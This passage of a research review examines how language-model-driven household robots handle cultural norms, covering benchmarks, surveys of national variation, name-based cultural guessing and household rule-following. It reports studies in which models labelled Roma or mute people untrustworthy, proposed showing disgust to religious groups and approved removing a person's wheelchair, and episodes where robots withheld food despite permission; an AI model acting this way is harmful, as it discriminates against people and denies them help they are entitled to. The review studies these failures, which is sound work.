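| Scenario in the local language | 0.051 |
| Also names the country and asks for decisions that reflect local values | 0.051 |
| Also asks for step-by-step reasoning | −0.079 |
| Also gives examples of local preferences | 0.319 |

Naming the country made no difference on average, but it made GPT-4o worse. Reasoning made the answers more varied, with models making the same choice all 100 times in 27% of cells, down from 59% with the plain scenario. However, the added variation often put the countries in the wrong order.

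Only the examples clearly helped, and Ng and Kasneci had written them to match the Moral Machine results. A prompt might describe people in the country as often favouring the larger group but sometimes the smaller one. The improvement therefore shows mainly that models can follow a description of local preferences, not that the examples brought out knowledge the models already had.

Ng and Kasneci argue that the gains were too uneven for the models to have simply copied the hints. With the examples, the share of cells that tracked the survey rose from 31% to 81% for status and from 33% to 63% for age, but fell from 46% to 25% for group size. More of GPT-4o's cells tracked the survey with the examples, but its tau did not rise. The gains would also be uneven if models followed hints except where they already had a strong tendency, such as helping the larger group. A family could still benefit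 by describing its own preferences to the robot, but the description would have to be accurate, and the robot might not follow it where its existing tendencies are strongest.

### Weak points in the comparison

The benchmark concerns deaths in car crashes, while the robots decide who gets a therapy session or a seat on the next train. Ng and Kasneci assume that countries rank in the same order in both settings, and acknowledge that they can't verify this. The assumption is plausible if a weak preference for sparing the young comes from a general respect for older people, but less so if people think differently about who should die and who should wait. In that case, a model could be right about care robots in China and still score lower because its answers differ from a survey about car crashes.

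Each country appears only in its own language, so the audit can't separate the effect of the country from that of the language or the translation. Each combination of choice and setting also has only one scenario, so any oddity in its wording affects a ninth of the results. The Moral Machine data date from 2016 and 2017, while the model runs date from April 2025. The appendix lists the DeepSeek model as "deepseek-chat", which was DeepSeek's name for its V3 model at the time, so the results reported for R1 may come from V3.

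The larger group, the younger person and the higher-status person were always option A, and models sometimes favour whichever option comes first. Ng and Kasneci checked for this by subtracting 5 and then 10 percentage points from every country's share of A choices. Tau barely changed, but that was almost inevitable because subtracting the same amount from every country can't reverse their order. If a model favoured the first option more in English than in Japanese, only swapping the options would reveal it. Position can't explain every result, though, because 64 of the 302 cells in which a model made the same choice all 100 times were for option B.

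The prompts also told the models who needed help and what was at stake. A robot in a living room would first have to notice that two people needed help and that helping one meant leaving the other.

### Noticing that a norm applies

In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognize social norms that their instructions don't mention. They built 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of 11 everyday tasks. A model receives a picture from the agent's point of view, an ordinary goal and a list of possible actions. It can reach each goal either by respecting a norm or by breaking it. An agent visiting a friend might have to fetch a ball that has rolled into someone's bedroom, or eat bread from a plate that it ought to wash afterwards.

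GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%, and did both in 20.3%. A broad reminder, such as to follow traffic rules, raised the share of trials in which they followed the norm to 43.9%, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8%. When the norm was to stay out of private rooms, the share rose from 0.7% with no reminder to 71.3% with the exact rule. The models in RobotValues also tended not to put privacy first unless told to, and often didn't even then.

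Some of the lowest scores may exaggerate the problem. None of the three models ever washed the plate or put the mop back without a reminder. But the task was only to eat the bread or clean the floor, and a run ended as soon as the model judged its task complete, so a model that would have tidied up afterwards had no chance to do so.

Stating a rule could also make it harder for an agent to reach its goal. In one task, the agent was lost and had to ask someone for directions without interrupting people who were already talking. When the prompt stated this rule, the agent followed it in 92.7% of trials, up from 68.7%, but it both followed the rule and got directions in only 42.7%, down from 56.0%. Some agents presumably avoided interrupting anyone by not asking for directions.

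Zhao and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 Pro different kinds of help, to find out what it lacked.

| Added to the prompt | Goal reached | Norm followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A hint from a small model trained for this | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| A description of the relevant facts in the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
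| The exact rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

Giving the model general norms hardly helped, while pointing out the relevant facts helped almost as much as stating the rule. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model's errors come more from failing to pick out what matters in a scene than from lacking the norms.

The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests, because some of the descriptions came close to stating the rule. The private-room description, for example, said that the ball was in someone else's bedroom and that the model should consider whether to enter. Nobody checked whether the norms from the database were relevant to the scenes, either. The hint from the trained model is better evidence, because that model received only the picture and the goal. When Zhao and colleagues withheld the picture from the trained model, Gemini followed the norm in 36.7% of trials, down from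 50.2%.

### Noticing is not the same as fitting in

NormAct assigns exactly one correct norm to each scene, regardless of who lives there. For example, a guest has to ask before taking a drink, and an agent has to walk up to a relative before speaking. An agent would lose marks for following the habits of a family that expects guests to help themselves or whose members call to each other from room to room. An agent could get a perfect score while applying the same manners in every home. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their norms are not culturally universal.

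NormAct therefore measures whether an agent notices that a norm applies, not whether it follows the right norm for the household. A robot must do both to behave properly. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a robot notices a norm in 25% of the situations where one applies, and picks the household's version 60% of the time when it notices. If it never complies by accident, it behaves properly in 0.25 × 0.60, or 15%, of those situations.

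| | Right version 60% of the time | Right version 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Notices 25% of norms | 15% | 22.5% |
| Notices 80% of norms | 48% | 72% |

Much better cultural knowledge adds only 7.5 percentage points for the robot that notices a quarter of norms, but 24 points for the one that notices 80%. Cultural bias could therefore become a larger share of robots' mistakes as they get better at noticing norms. A robot that behaves badly in a Turkish home today may not have noticed the slippers, in which case it would behave just as badly in an American home with the same rule.

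A test of cultural fit would need a scene whose correct answer differs between cultures. Researchers could ask people in several countries what a visitor should do in NormAct's bedroom scene, then score the agent separately against each country's answers. The same comparison would distinguish a cultural bias about privacy from a general one.

### People described by nationality or religion

So far the country has described the robot's surroundings, but it can also describe a person. A model might then treat people differently because of who they are. Hundt, Azeem and colleagues tested this in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), which appeared in the *International Journal of Social Robotics* in 2025. Promptfoo's *LLM Robot Bias & Violence* (2024), an entry in a database of model weaknesses, lists GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini, Llama 2 and Mistral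 7B among the affected models, all now old.

The 2024 version of the study has 16 tasks. In one, a household cleaning robot decides whether its owner wants the house very clean, moderately clean or acceptable. In others, a robot chooses how far from a person to stand, how much to trust them, what expression to show them or how urgently to rescue them. Hundt and colleagues described the person by a trait such as gender, age, disability, ethnicity, one of 24 nationalities or one of seven religious categories, including atheist. The language model then rated each option as it would for SayCan.

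SayCan multiplies that rating by the robot's chance of carrying out the action, but Hundt and colleagues assumed that the robot could carry out every option equally well. Their assumption leaves out the effect of the surroundings on the decision. This probably matters little for these tasks, because a robot in a living room can usually stand near a person or far away with equal ease. In those cases, a bias in the language model's rating would directly affect the robot's choice.

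The models labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "European" or "able-bodied". King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025), a summary of the journal version, reports that every model was prone to discrimination and approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. In separate safety tests, the models overwhelmingly accepted a command to take away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane.

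One model also proposed that the robot show disgust to people identified as Christian, Muslim or Jewish. The wording of the task may have contributed, because one version offered only six expressions, four of them negative and none neutral. However, happiness was among the six, so the model did not have to choose disgust.

These results don't show how often a robot would discriminate in a home. The prompts gave the person's nationality or religion along with the decision, but a robot folding towels may not have that information in its instructions. Hundt and colleagues wanted to find out what would happen if developers let this information into the prompt. It could come from conversation, a camera system that guesses people's traits, or notes the robot stored earlier.

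The study also raises a problem for fitting robots to cultures. Its distance task builds on earlier work in which a robot kept different distances from people depending on their assumed culture. If a model keeps a robot further from Romanians than from Argentinians, one researcher could call this cultural knowledge and another could call it unequal treatment. On cleanliness, Hundt and colleagues lean towards the second view. They argue that a person's identity does not cause their preferences and that using it to predict those preferences may be discriminatory.

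These cases differ in whether the treatment serves a preference of the people being treated. A robot that keeps more distance from Romanians is acting on a preference that Romanians expressed in a survey, even if many individual Romanians don't share it. Trusting Roma people less serves no preference of theirs, so no survey of what they want could justify it. The same test rules out lower rescue priority and a look of disgust.

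A robot can't easily separate acceptable uses of such information from unacceptable ones. Suppose it learns that the small dish on the hall shelf is a shrine, and records the family's religion in its notes so that it won't throw away the offerings. If every later prompt includes those notes, the family's religion will also be in the prompt when the robot decides whom to trust or help first. A note containing only the instruction "never move anything on the hall shelf" would protect the offerings equally well without revealing the family's beliefs to the model.

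## Is a country the right unit, or the household?

The robot can only make a note about the hall shelf after someone has told it about the shelf. On its first morning in a home, it has no notes, and the country is an obvious starting point for its guesses. The evidence on whether the country is a good starting point comes from surveys of people and from language models answering questions in chat, not from robots.

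### The case for starting with the country

The country gives a robot a useful first guess about the home, because everyday norms differ between countries and the robot can identify its country as soon as someone switches it on. The robot can correct that guess later.

Some researchers object that countries are artificial units. Palikot, Haas and Kryś, in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, reply that borders still shape how people live and think, citing North and South Korea. A national default also has a practical advantage, since it treats next-door neighbours alike and the robot can apply it without knowing anything about them.

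A robot can easily find out which country it is in, since its settings probably include an address. But the people in the house may have learned their habits in another country. The argument for using the country as the unit also depends on the robot's language model knowing that country's norms and on homes there being similar.

### How much of the variation lies between countries

Researchers can split the variation in people's answers to a question into differences between country averages and differences among people in the same country.

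Differences between countries account for only a small part of the variation in people's broad values. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three sets of surveys, the largest with almost 85,000 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement about values across countries, which they say refutes strong claims that culture determines values. Only conformity values seemed to be shared by people in the same country. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, combined 558 studies that used a well-known set of work-related values and found that about 80% of the variation was within countries.

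How much of the variation in people's answers country accounts for depends on the topic. In World Values Survey data from 87,882 people in 59 countries, Palikot and colleagues found that country accounted for 31% of the variation in answers about sexuality, 26% for religion, and 9% for science and technology. *Interpersonal value regulates infection-risky social contact across 61 societies* reports a share of 7% for touching people in greeting and 3% for feeling comfortable with physical contact. It also cites a study of 21 psychological measures in 69 societies, where the median share was 10%.

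These figures somewhat understate the importance of country, because careless answers add to the differences among individuals but hardly affect country averages. If 10% of the variation lies between countries and 30% is noise from such answers, country accounts for 10 of the remaining 70 points, or about 14%.

A low share can also mean that people nearly everywhere agree. According to *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, people in rural Bangladesh and urban Australia typically found the same behaviours inappropriate. For norms like these, one default would work almost anywhere. If people within every country disagree with each other, neither a worldwide nor a national default would help much.

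The share of variation that lies between countries may be changing too. Greenfield (2013) argues that cities, schooling and the internet have made countries more alike and the people within each country more different. But *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) compared repeated surveys from 76 countries and found that countries had moved apart on tolerance and self-expression, particularly rich Western countries from the rest. Within the same region, though, countries had become more alike.

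### What a 10% share is worth

Suppose households around the world rate late-evening vacuuming from 0 (unacceptable) to 100 (fine). The average is 50 and the standard deviation is 20, so a robot that guesses 50 for every home has a typical error of 20 points. If it knows the true average for the country, its typical error is

error = 20 × √(1 − share of variance between countries)

| Share between countries | Typical error | Improvement on guessing 50 |
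|---|---|---|
| 3% | 19.7 | 2% |
| 10% | 19.0 | 5% |
| 30% | 16.7 | 16% |
| 90% | 6.3 | 68% |

If country accounts for 10% of the variation between households, knowing the country reduces the typical error from 20 points to 19. A language model would gain even less, because it has to estimate the country's average. In the models that Eriksson and colleagues tested, these estimates correlated at about 0.3 with the surveyed averages. With that correlation, the estimates would explain 0.3² × 10%, or 0.9%, of the variation between households, and the typical error would be 19.9 points.

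The advantage of knowing the country also shrinks once anyone in the home gives the robot an answer. Suppose a resident's rough answer is typically off by 15 points, and the robot combines it with its first guess, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. The typical error falls to 11.8 points if the first guess was the country's true average and to 12.0 if it was the world average, a difference of 0.2 points.

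Saucier, Kenner and colleagues (2015) give a good reply to this in *Cross-cultural differences in a global "survey of world views"*, where they warn that shares of variance look deceptively small and that 10% is not a small effect. This is clearest when a robot has to make a yes-or-no choice. In the invented cases below, the robot guesses whether the people in a home take their shoes off at the door, and half the homes are in each of two countries.

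| Homes that take shoes off | Share between countries | Correct without the country | Correct with the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% in A, 34% in B | 10% | 50% | 66% |
| 89% in A, 61% in B | 10% | 75% | 75% |
| 95% in A, 15% in B | 65% | 55% | 90% |

In the top row, country explains 10% of the variance, and knowing it raises the robot's accuracy by 16 points because most homes in A do the opposite of most homes in B. In the middle row, country explains the same share, but knowing it doesn't improve accuracy because most homes in both countries take their shoes off. Knowing the country helps the robot decide only when the majority practice differs between countries, and the share of variance alone can't show whether it does.

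### Norms that follow borders more closely

The bottom row of the table is the best case for national defaults. If nearly all households in one country take their shoes off at home and few in another do, country predicts this habit very well, even if it predicts little about broad values. The share therefore has to be measured separately for each norm.

Saucier and colleagues come closest to doing this for family life. They put 281 statements and questions to students and analysed the answers from 30 countries.

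| Statement or group of questions | Share between countries |
|---|---|
| How often a person attends religious meetings | 39% |
| Children generally live with their parents until they marry | 31% |
| A mother sleeps with her child until well past its second birthday | 30% |
| Ageing parents generally live with their children | 26% |
| Average of all 281 | 12% |
| Average of ten questions about values | 8% |

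Living arrangements are three or four times as closely tied to country as values are. This matters for a robot that labels rooms by their contents, because a child's bedding may belong in the parents' bedroom.

However, the three statements about living arrangements began with "In this society", so the students were describing their country, not their own homes. Descriptions of the same country should differ less than the students' households do, which probably makes these shares too high. The wording can't fully explain the high shares, because six similarly worded statements about how strict a country's norms are had an average share of only 7%.

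None of the 281 items asked about shoes. Polls on shoes found Americans divided enough to suggest that some countries would be poor guides even to this norm. The share can also vary widely within one survey, as it did between Li and colleagues' allergy and bathroom scenarios.

### Region, class, religion and generation

Other groups may describe a household better than its country does. Palikot and colleagues repeated their analysis with 791 regions and with 3,524 towns and villages, and found that mostly the same topics varied most and least. A regional default would therefore probably be most useful for the topics where a national one already helps. A group can also be larger than a country, like the one labelled "Arab" in the Nao distance experiment.

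Class may matter more than country or household. In the World Economic Forum's *Do you culturally stereotype your colleagues?* (2016), Taras says he could predict a person's cultural values fairly accurately from their income, but would probably be wrong if he used their nationality. The claim comes from research on values at work, so it may not hold for household norms about shoes or leftovers. If it does, the first buyers of household robots, who are likely to be well off, may resemble each other across countries more than national surveys suggest.

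Religion differs strongly both between and within countries. Attendance at religious meetings had one of the two largest shares of variation between countries among all 281 items, yet 61% of its variation was still among people in the same country. Knowing whether it was in India or Sweden would help a robot decide what to do with a candle stub, but the robot still wouldn't know whether the family keeps a shrine.

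Norms also change over decades, and may differ between generations. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* compares ratings from 22 societies about twenty years apart, on a six-point scale. Crying became more acceptable in all 22, by 0.56 points on average, and listening to music on headphones in 21, by 0.48. Flirting and arguing became less acceptable in most. The surveys don't establish that generations differ, since they sampled different people each time and most were young. But a grandfather who formed his views in the 1970s might find headphones at the table rude while his grandson sees nothing wrong with them.

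Even one person's answers change over time. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* followed people for up to 11 years and found that between 41% and 55% of the variation in each value came from changes in the same person's answers. Some of this variation must be noise, and values may change faster than habits. But a robot that recorded a family's preferences only once could follow preferences the family no longer holds.

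Migration most directly breaks the link between where people live and their habits. Averaging the defaults for the old and new countries would have failed for the immigrants surveyed in Sweden, who were stricter about handwashing than people in either country.

### Guessing a culture from a name

If the country is too coarse a unit, a designer may look for clues about the people themselves, and a name is the easiest to get. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI analysis in which the user's name was the most common single fact in a chatbot's stored memories.

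Pawar and colleagues tested whether language models adapt their answers to the culture a user's name suggests. They took 900 popular first names, 30 from each of 30 countries, and treated each country as one culture. They told four models the user's name and asked everyday questions in English about food, clothing and traditions. Another language model judged whether each answer leaned towards the culture the name came from, and it agreed with human judges 91% of the time.

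The effect was modest for most names. Adding a name raised the share of answers that leaned towards its culture from 0.1% to 5% for clothing and from 6.1% to 9.8% for traditions. For names from some countries, including Japan, Korea and India, the increase reached 20 to 35 percentage points. All the models are now old, and they gave suggestions in chat rather than acting in a home.

Names that several countries share caused a further problem. Pawar and colleagues asked the models to list the countries a name might come from, and then to choose one. For 92.5% of Canadian names, the models included Canada in the list but chose another country. The same happened for 55% of Brazilian names and 20% of Italian names.

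Some of this happens because the models have to pick one country. The United States has about eight times as many people as Canada, so it is the best single guess for someone called Mark, even though it is wrong for every Canadian Mark. Population can't explain all of it, because the models often assigned Mexican names to Spain, which has less than half as many people as Mexico.

A robot would have to go further than these models did, from the name to a country, from the country to a norm, and from the norm to an action. Suppose a new lodger called Ali moves in. In this invented city, 60% of people called Ali come from families with roots in the country that the model picks. Of those families, 80% want shoes off indoors, compared with 50% of everyone else. The chance that Ali wants shoes off is then

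0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.68

The name is a weak clue, and a robot that treated it as a fact would be wrong about one in three people called Ali. Adaptation becomes stereotyping when the robot applies a statement about a group to a person without checking whether it is true of them. The robot might ask a lodger called Mark rather than assume. The same people would also face these mistakes repeatedly, because every robot that runs the model would make the same assumption about Ali.

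A person's face is a worse clue to their habits at home than their country is, because it doesn't show where they grew up or who raised them. Software that guesses a person's background from a camera image also adds errors.

Pawar and colleagues acknowledge that some people welcome suggestions that fit their background, but they did not ask any users how they felt. They want models to be open about what they assume. In chat, the assumption was often visible in the opening greeting. If a robot moves Ali's shoes without explanation, he may never learn that his name was the reason.

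### A home whose members disagree

A household can also be too large a unit. For example, four people might share a home. Elena, who moved to the country as an adult, wants all shoes in the cupboard. Her husband Paul and their teenage son Leo don't much mind. Paul's mother Ruth has a bad hip. She wears shoes indoors because slippers make her unsteady, and she keeps them beside her chair because she can't bend down to the cupboard.

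Suppose they rate "the robot puts all shoes in the cupboard" from −2.5 to +2.5. Elena gives it +2, Paul and Leo +0.5 each, and Ruth −2. The average is +0.25, so a robot that followed it would put Ruth's shoes where she can't reach them. This is the same problem as with a national default, on a smaller scale. Housekeep's scoring has the same weakness, since it reduced its annotators' disagreements to one majority answer.

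More cultural knowledge would not have helped either, because Ruth's reason is medical and can't be inferred from her country, religion or name. She needs a rule about one person's shoes and one chair. Leo's bedroom might need a rule that Leo sets, while the local council, not the family, decides what goes in which recycling bin.

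## Can instructions, examples or training fit a robot to a household?

Ruth's rule about her shoes isn't in any survey of her country, so the robot has to get it some other way. Experts could write down what people like her tend to want, she could show the robot where the shoes go, or someone could state the rule. Engineers could also train the model on more norms, or the robot could ask. These methods leave very different amounts of work to the household. In one of the tests below, care-home residents used a robot in their own rooms for two weeks. The other tests took place in a laboratory, in simulated homes or entirely in text.

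### Knowledge from experts

CARESSES, a European and Japanese project begun in 2017, aimed to build a culturally competent robot for older people. *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (Bruno, Chong and colleagues, 2017) describes a plan in which specialists in transcultural nursing, the care of patients from different cultures, would supply the robot's first assumptions and each user would then correct them.

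In one scenario the specialists wrote, a robot meets Mrs Christou, a 75-year-old Greek Cypriot who moved to the UK at 20. Its stored knowledge includes the Greek Cypriot respect for hierarchy, so it asks whether she would prefer to be called Kyria Maria. She would, and if the guess had been wrong, she could have corrected it with a short answer. But the robot also hugs her before it asks her anything, and it can't undo a hug she finds inappropriate, as people found some of the touches in Ren and Belpaeme's study.

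Some expert knowledge has to become numbers before a robot can use it. For conversational distance, Bruno and colleagues did this with fuzzy logic, a way of reasoning with categories that a thing can partly belong to. They took the individualism scores of 110 countries, on a scale from 0 to 100, and an algorithm sorted them into a low and a high group. They then wrote two rules, that the robot should stand close if the score is low and far if it is high. A country in between belongs partly to both groups, and the robot blends the two distances. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a country might be 80% "low" and 20% "high", with 60 cm as "close" and 110 cm as "far":

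distance = 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 110 = 70 cm

The real mapping gave distances of 69.9 cm for the average Arab score and 100.7 cm for Germany. Bruno and colleagues say this agrees with the Nao experiment, where the distances were about 66 and 86 cm. The rules guaranteed a larger distance for Germany, so the comparison could only test the sizes, and Germany's was about 15 cm too large.

They then added a rule that men keep larger distances than women. The resulting settings, given to two decimal places, would make the robot stand about 24 cm further from a man than from a woman of the same nationality. The generalisation behind the rule is doubtful, because women in the 42-country survey wanted about 4 cm more distance from strangers than men did.

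*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested the project's robot in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. *The CARESSES study protocol* called for recruiting 45 residents, 15 each from the English, Indian and Japanese cultures, but only 33 completed the trial, three of them Japanese. The researchers randomly assigned each resident to a robot with the full software, one with a limited version, or their usual care. The robot, a humanoid called Pepper about 1.2 m tall, could chat, play music and make video calls. It visited for six sessions of up to three hours.

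The full version started with stored knowledge about the resident's culture. With an English resident, it might wave and bring up football, while the limited version might bow and ask about sumo wrestling. In the second week, both versions adjusted to what the resident had told them.

| Average emotional wellbeing, 0 to 100 | Before | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Full version (12 people) | 83.0 | 89.3 |
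| Limited version (11 people) | 74.2 | 74.9 |
| No robot (10 people) | 82.8 | 67.6 |

The group with the full version did significantly better than the group without a robot. About 70% of that gap came from the decline among the ten people without a robot. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some of them may have been disappointed not to get one. The full version had no significant advantage over the limited one, so the trial doesn't show that the cultural knowledge helped.

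Residents also rated how culturally competent their robot seemed. After two weeks, the full version scored 22.4 out of 28 and the limited one 21.3. Over the second week, when both were adjusting to the resident, the full version's rating rose by 1.6 points and the limited one's by 1.8. A robot that starts with poor guesses and learns from the answers may end up rated almost as highly, though 23 people are too few to rule out a real difference. The robots did no housework, and because they stayed where the resident wanted them, the trial did not test the distance formula.

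With this approach, residents only have to say which culture they identify with and answer questions in conversation. Experts do most of the work, and they have to repeat it for every culture. The full version also generalized from residents' answers. If an English resident said he liked sumo, it would guess that he valued other parts of Japanese culture too. This saves questions when the guess is right, but leads to several wrong assumptions if he only likes the sport.

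### Examples from the resident

*TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) fits a robot to a person rather than a culture. A resident types in a few examples of where things go.

| Object | Place |
|---|---|
| Yellow shirt | Drawer |
| White socks | Drawer |
| Dark purple shirt | Closet |
| Black shirt | Closet |

A language model takes examples of where clothes go and writes a general rule that fits them: "Put light-colored clothes in the drawer and dark-colored clothes in the closet." It applies the rule to objects it has no example for, so a beige shirt goes in the drawer and black socks go in the closet. When the model worked straight from the examples without writing a rule first, it put the black socks in the drawer and the beige shirt in the closet.

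Wu and colleagues measured the difference on 96 written scenarios, each with two to five places to put things and two examples per place.

| What the model worked from | New objects placed correctly |
|---|---|
| Common sense, with no examples | 45.6% |
| The examples | 78.5% |
| The examples and its own summary | 91.2% |
| A summary written by a person | 97.5% |

Using common sense alone, the model made sensible choices, but often not the ones the person wanted. This shows how little a common-sense prior can predict about how one person organizes their cupboards, although the researchers designed the scenarios to include many different ways of sorting.

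A real robot with one arm then tidied objects off a laboratory floor and put 85.0% of them in the right place. The language model chose the right place for every object the robot had located and recognised. The errors came from failing to spot an object, misidentifying it or mishandling it. The robot had help that a home wouldn't provide, since ceiling cameras tracked it and the researchers had entered the position of every container.

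The summary also made recognition easier, because a robot that only needs to tell light clothes from dark ones doesn't have to recognise a kurta or a cardigan. With a short list of categories taken from the rule, the vision model identified 95.5% of the objects, compared with 52.3% when it had to choose among the names of all the objects in the tests.

Providing two examples for each place is easy in one room, but a home with 60 shelves, drawers and hooks would need 120. Examples also don't show why an object belongs somewhere. If the family shows the robot three pairs of shoes in the cupboard and Ruth's black pair beside her chair, the model might infer that black shoes belong beside chairs. The rule is a plain sentence, so someone could at least read and correct it.

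LLM-Personalize, the planner that Han and colleagues trained on the Housekeep annotators' answers, stores its preferences in the model's parameters, so a household has no written sentence to correct. The model first learned by copying a program that had the list of correct places for objects, then by training on its own successful plans. To use this method for one home, a family would have to supply such a list or judge a great many placements.

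Newer systems pick up preferences from ordinary conversation. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests this in simulated homes, where one language model controls a robot over a week and another plays the residents. The robot can look up lasting facts that software has stored from earlier conversations. In one episode, Margaret asks for her usual bowl. She has called the blue bowl hers and her husband Arthur has called the green one his, so the robot passes only if Margaret ends up holding the blue one.

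On average, six leading models, each from a different developer, passed 87.4% of the episodes about memory and personal preferences. They passed only 66.1% of the episodes in which they had to work out what another person knew or believed, for instance when a resident didn't know that someone had moved an object. GPT-5.6 Sol did better with a short list of stored facts (77.4%) than with the full text of every earlier scene (67.0%). In every episode's stored history, though, the robot had behaved correctly all week, whereas a real robot would have to deal with the consequences of its own earlier mistakes.

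### Rules the household has stated

Arthur and Margaret revealed their preferences in passing, but a family can also state its rules. One set of LUDIUS episodes follows a family celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year. The robot's instructions include the household rules, for example that elders get their food before children and that nobody eats seaweed soup before an exam. The robot has to fulfil each request without breaking the rules, so refusing or doing nothing counts as a failure. The table shows pass rates on the 100 episodes for some of the models.

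| Model | Passed |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 87% |
| Grok 4.7 | 87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77% |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 72% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open) | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (open) | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 37% |
| Gemma 4 26B (open) | 27% |

A model could pass many of these episodes by knowing Korean customs and ignoring the rules. To check for this, Kim and colleagues reversed the rules in 11 episodes, so that children ate before elders, for example, and ran seven frontier models again. Of the 57 cases in which a model had passed under the original rule, the models also passed 56 under the reversed rule. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, gave things to elders with both hands under the original rule and with one hand under the reversed rule. In the one failure, Gemini 4 Argon used up its budget by repeatedly searching its memory, so the result doesn't show that the model preferred the old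 custom.

This is the best evidence so far that a family can override a model's prior by stating a rule, but it covers only one simulated family and 11 episodes. Running seven models on each episode gave 77 cases, and the analysis leaves out the 20 in which a model did not pass under the original rule. Only one of the remaining 57 cases came from GPT-4o. Kim and colleagues say that varying the stated rules for this one family doesn't establish that the result holds for other households or cultures.

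A robot can also follow a rule and still get the situation wrong. In another Seollal episode, Emma wants something filling before an exam. The robot should bring her rice cakes from the ceremony table, because her grandmother has said that everyone may now share them. In all eight runs that Kim and colleagues describe, the robot warned her off the seaweed soup or planned to avoid it, but four runs still failed. In two, the robot withheld the ceremony food despite the grandmother's permission. In another, GPT-6 Astra agreed that Emma should have rice cakes but never fetched them. Families often make such exceptions, and each one changes a rule the robot already has.

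### Why did the small models do so much worse?

The small models in RobotValues usually failed to put a value such as privacy ahead of their default choice when prompted to do so. The two tests differ in too many ways to show that larger models have solved the problem.

Model size probably matters, but it can't fully explain the scores. In the Seollal episodes, Qwen3.8-27B beat Qwen3.5-397B, a model from the same developer with almost 15 times as many parameters. Some low scores also had little to do with rules. GPT-4o and several open models often wrote a reply without giving the command to say it aloud, so the residents heard nothing.

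The wording also differed. "Serve elders before children" names an action, but a model given "privacy" has to work out which action would protect it. In NormAct, the same models did better when given the exact rule than when given a broad reminder, so wording matters even when model size doesn't change. The tasks differed too. A model in RobotValues picked one action from a list after seeing a single picture, whereas a robot in LUDIUS could look around, speak to people and try again.

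Finally, the two results count different cases. The 56 out of 57 includes only cases that a model had passed under the original rule, while the low RobotValues scores come only from requests that went against a model's default. The cause is still unknown, but researchers could separate these explanations by giving small models exact rules for the RobotValues pictures and giving frontier models only the instruction "respect your elders" at Seollal.

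### Rules that nobody thinks to state

Each LUDIUS episode was written to test a particular rule, so the robot could be given that rule in advance. A real family doesn't know which of its norms will matter next week. It may well tell the robot to keep quiet after ten in the evening because a neighbour has complained about noise, but it is much less likely to say that flowers from the shrine aren't rubbish, because nobody in the house has ever thought they were. Residents rarely state the norms they take for granted, and those are the norms a robot from elsewhere is most likely to break.

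Invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the family has stated 40% of the norms that come up in a week. The robot follows 98% of those and guesses correctly for 60% of the rest, so it gets this share right:

0.40 × 0.98 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.75

If the robot obeyed the stated rules perfectly, its accuracy would rise by less than one percentage point. If the family stated 60% of the norms instead, the robot would get 83% right.

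### Training on written norms

Engineers could improve the model's guesses so that a family has to state fewer rules. Prompts in the local language made models slightly better at estimating everyday norms, and examples of local preferences helped when they were accurate. Two projects from 2026 trained models on collections of norms, but both used only text and no robot.

In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,636 norms for 19 cultures from three existing datasets. They used language models to turn these into 4,192 everyday situations that don't mention the norm. In one, a colleague leaving a German workplace receives a present. The expected answer is to open it in front of everyone. Thanking everyone warmly and opening it at home sounds just as polite, but it breaks the norm.

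Several models answered each question, and an automatic grader scored the answers. Yuan and colleagues used pairs of better and worse answers to train a *reward model*, a program that scores any answer. Its scores work like the worths in RobotValues' Bradley–Terry ranking, but on a logarithmic scale, so an answer that scores one point more than another has a 73% chance of being the better one. They then trained other models to give answers that score highly. In a variant, the models earned a further reward for basing their answer on the right norm. GPT-5.6 Sol graded the trained models' answers to 222 test questions from 1 to 5.

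| Model | Before | After training | With the reward for the right norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.27 | 3.69 | 3.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.29 | 3.02 | 3.09 |

On a separate test with its own grading, scored out of 100, the basic training raised the DeepSeek model's score by almost 12 points and Qwen3-4B's by 1.4, but did not change Qwen3-8B's. Answers got worse in situations where a model had clearly identified the norm before training. Some of that decline may be chance, since a model that does very well once will often do less well the next time.

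*NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two models. The first writes down the norms that apply to a question, and the second uses them to answer it. When someone asks for advice about sunscreen, for example, the norms can prompt the second model to also mention suitable clothing. The training data began with 610 norms from 124 countries and regions, about five for each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 expanded them into 1,290 situations in which someone was about to act, had followed the norm or had broken it.

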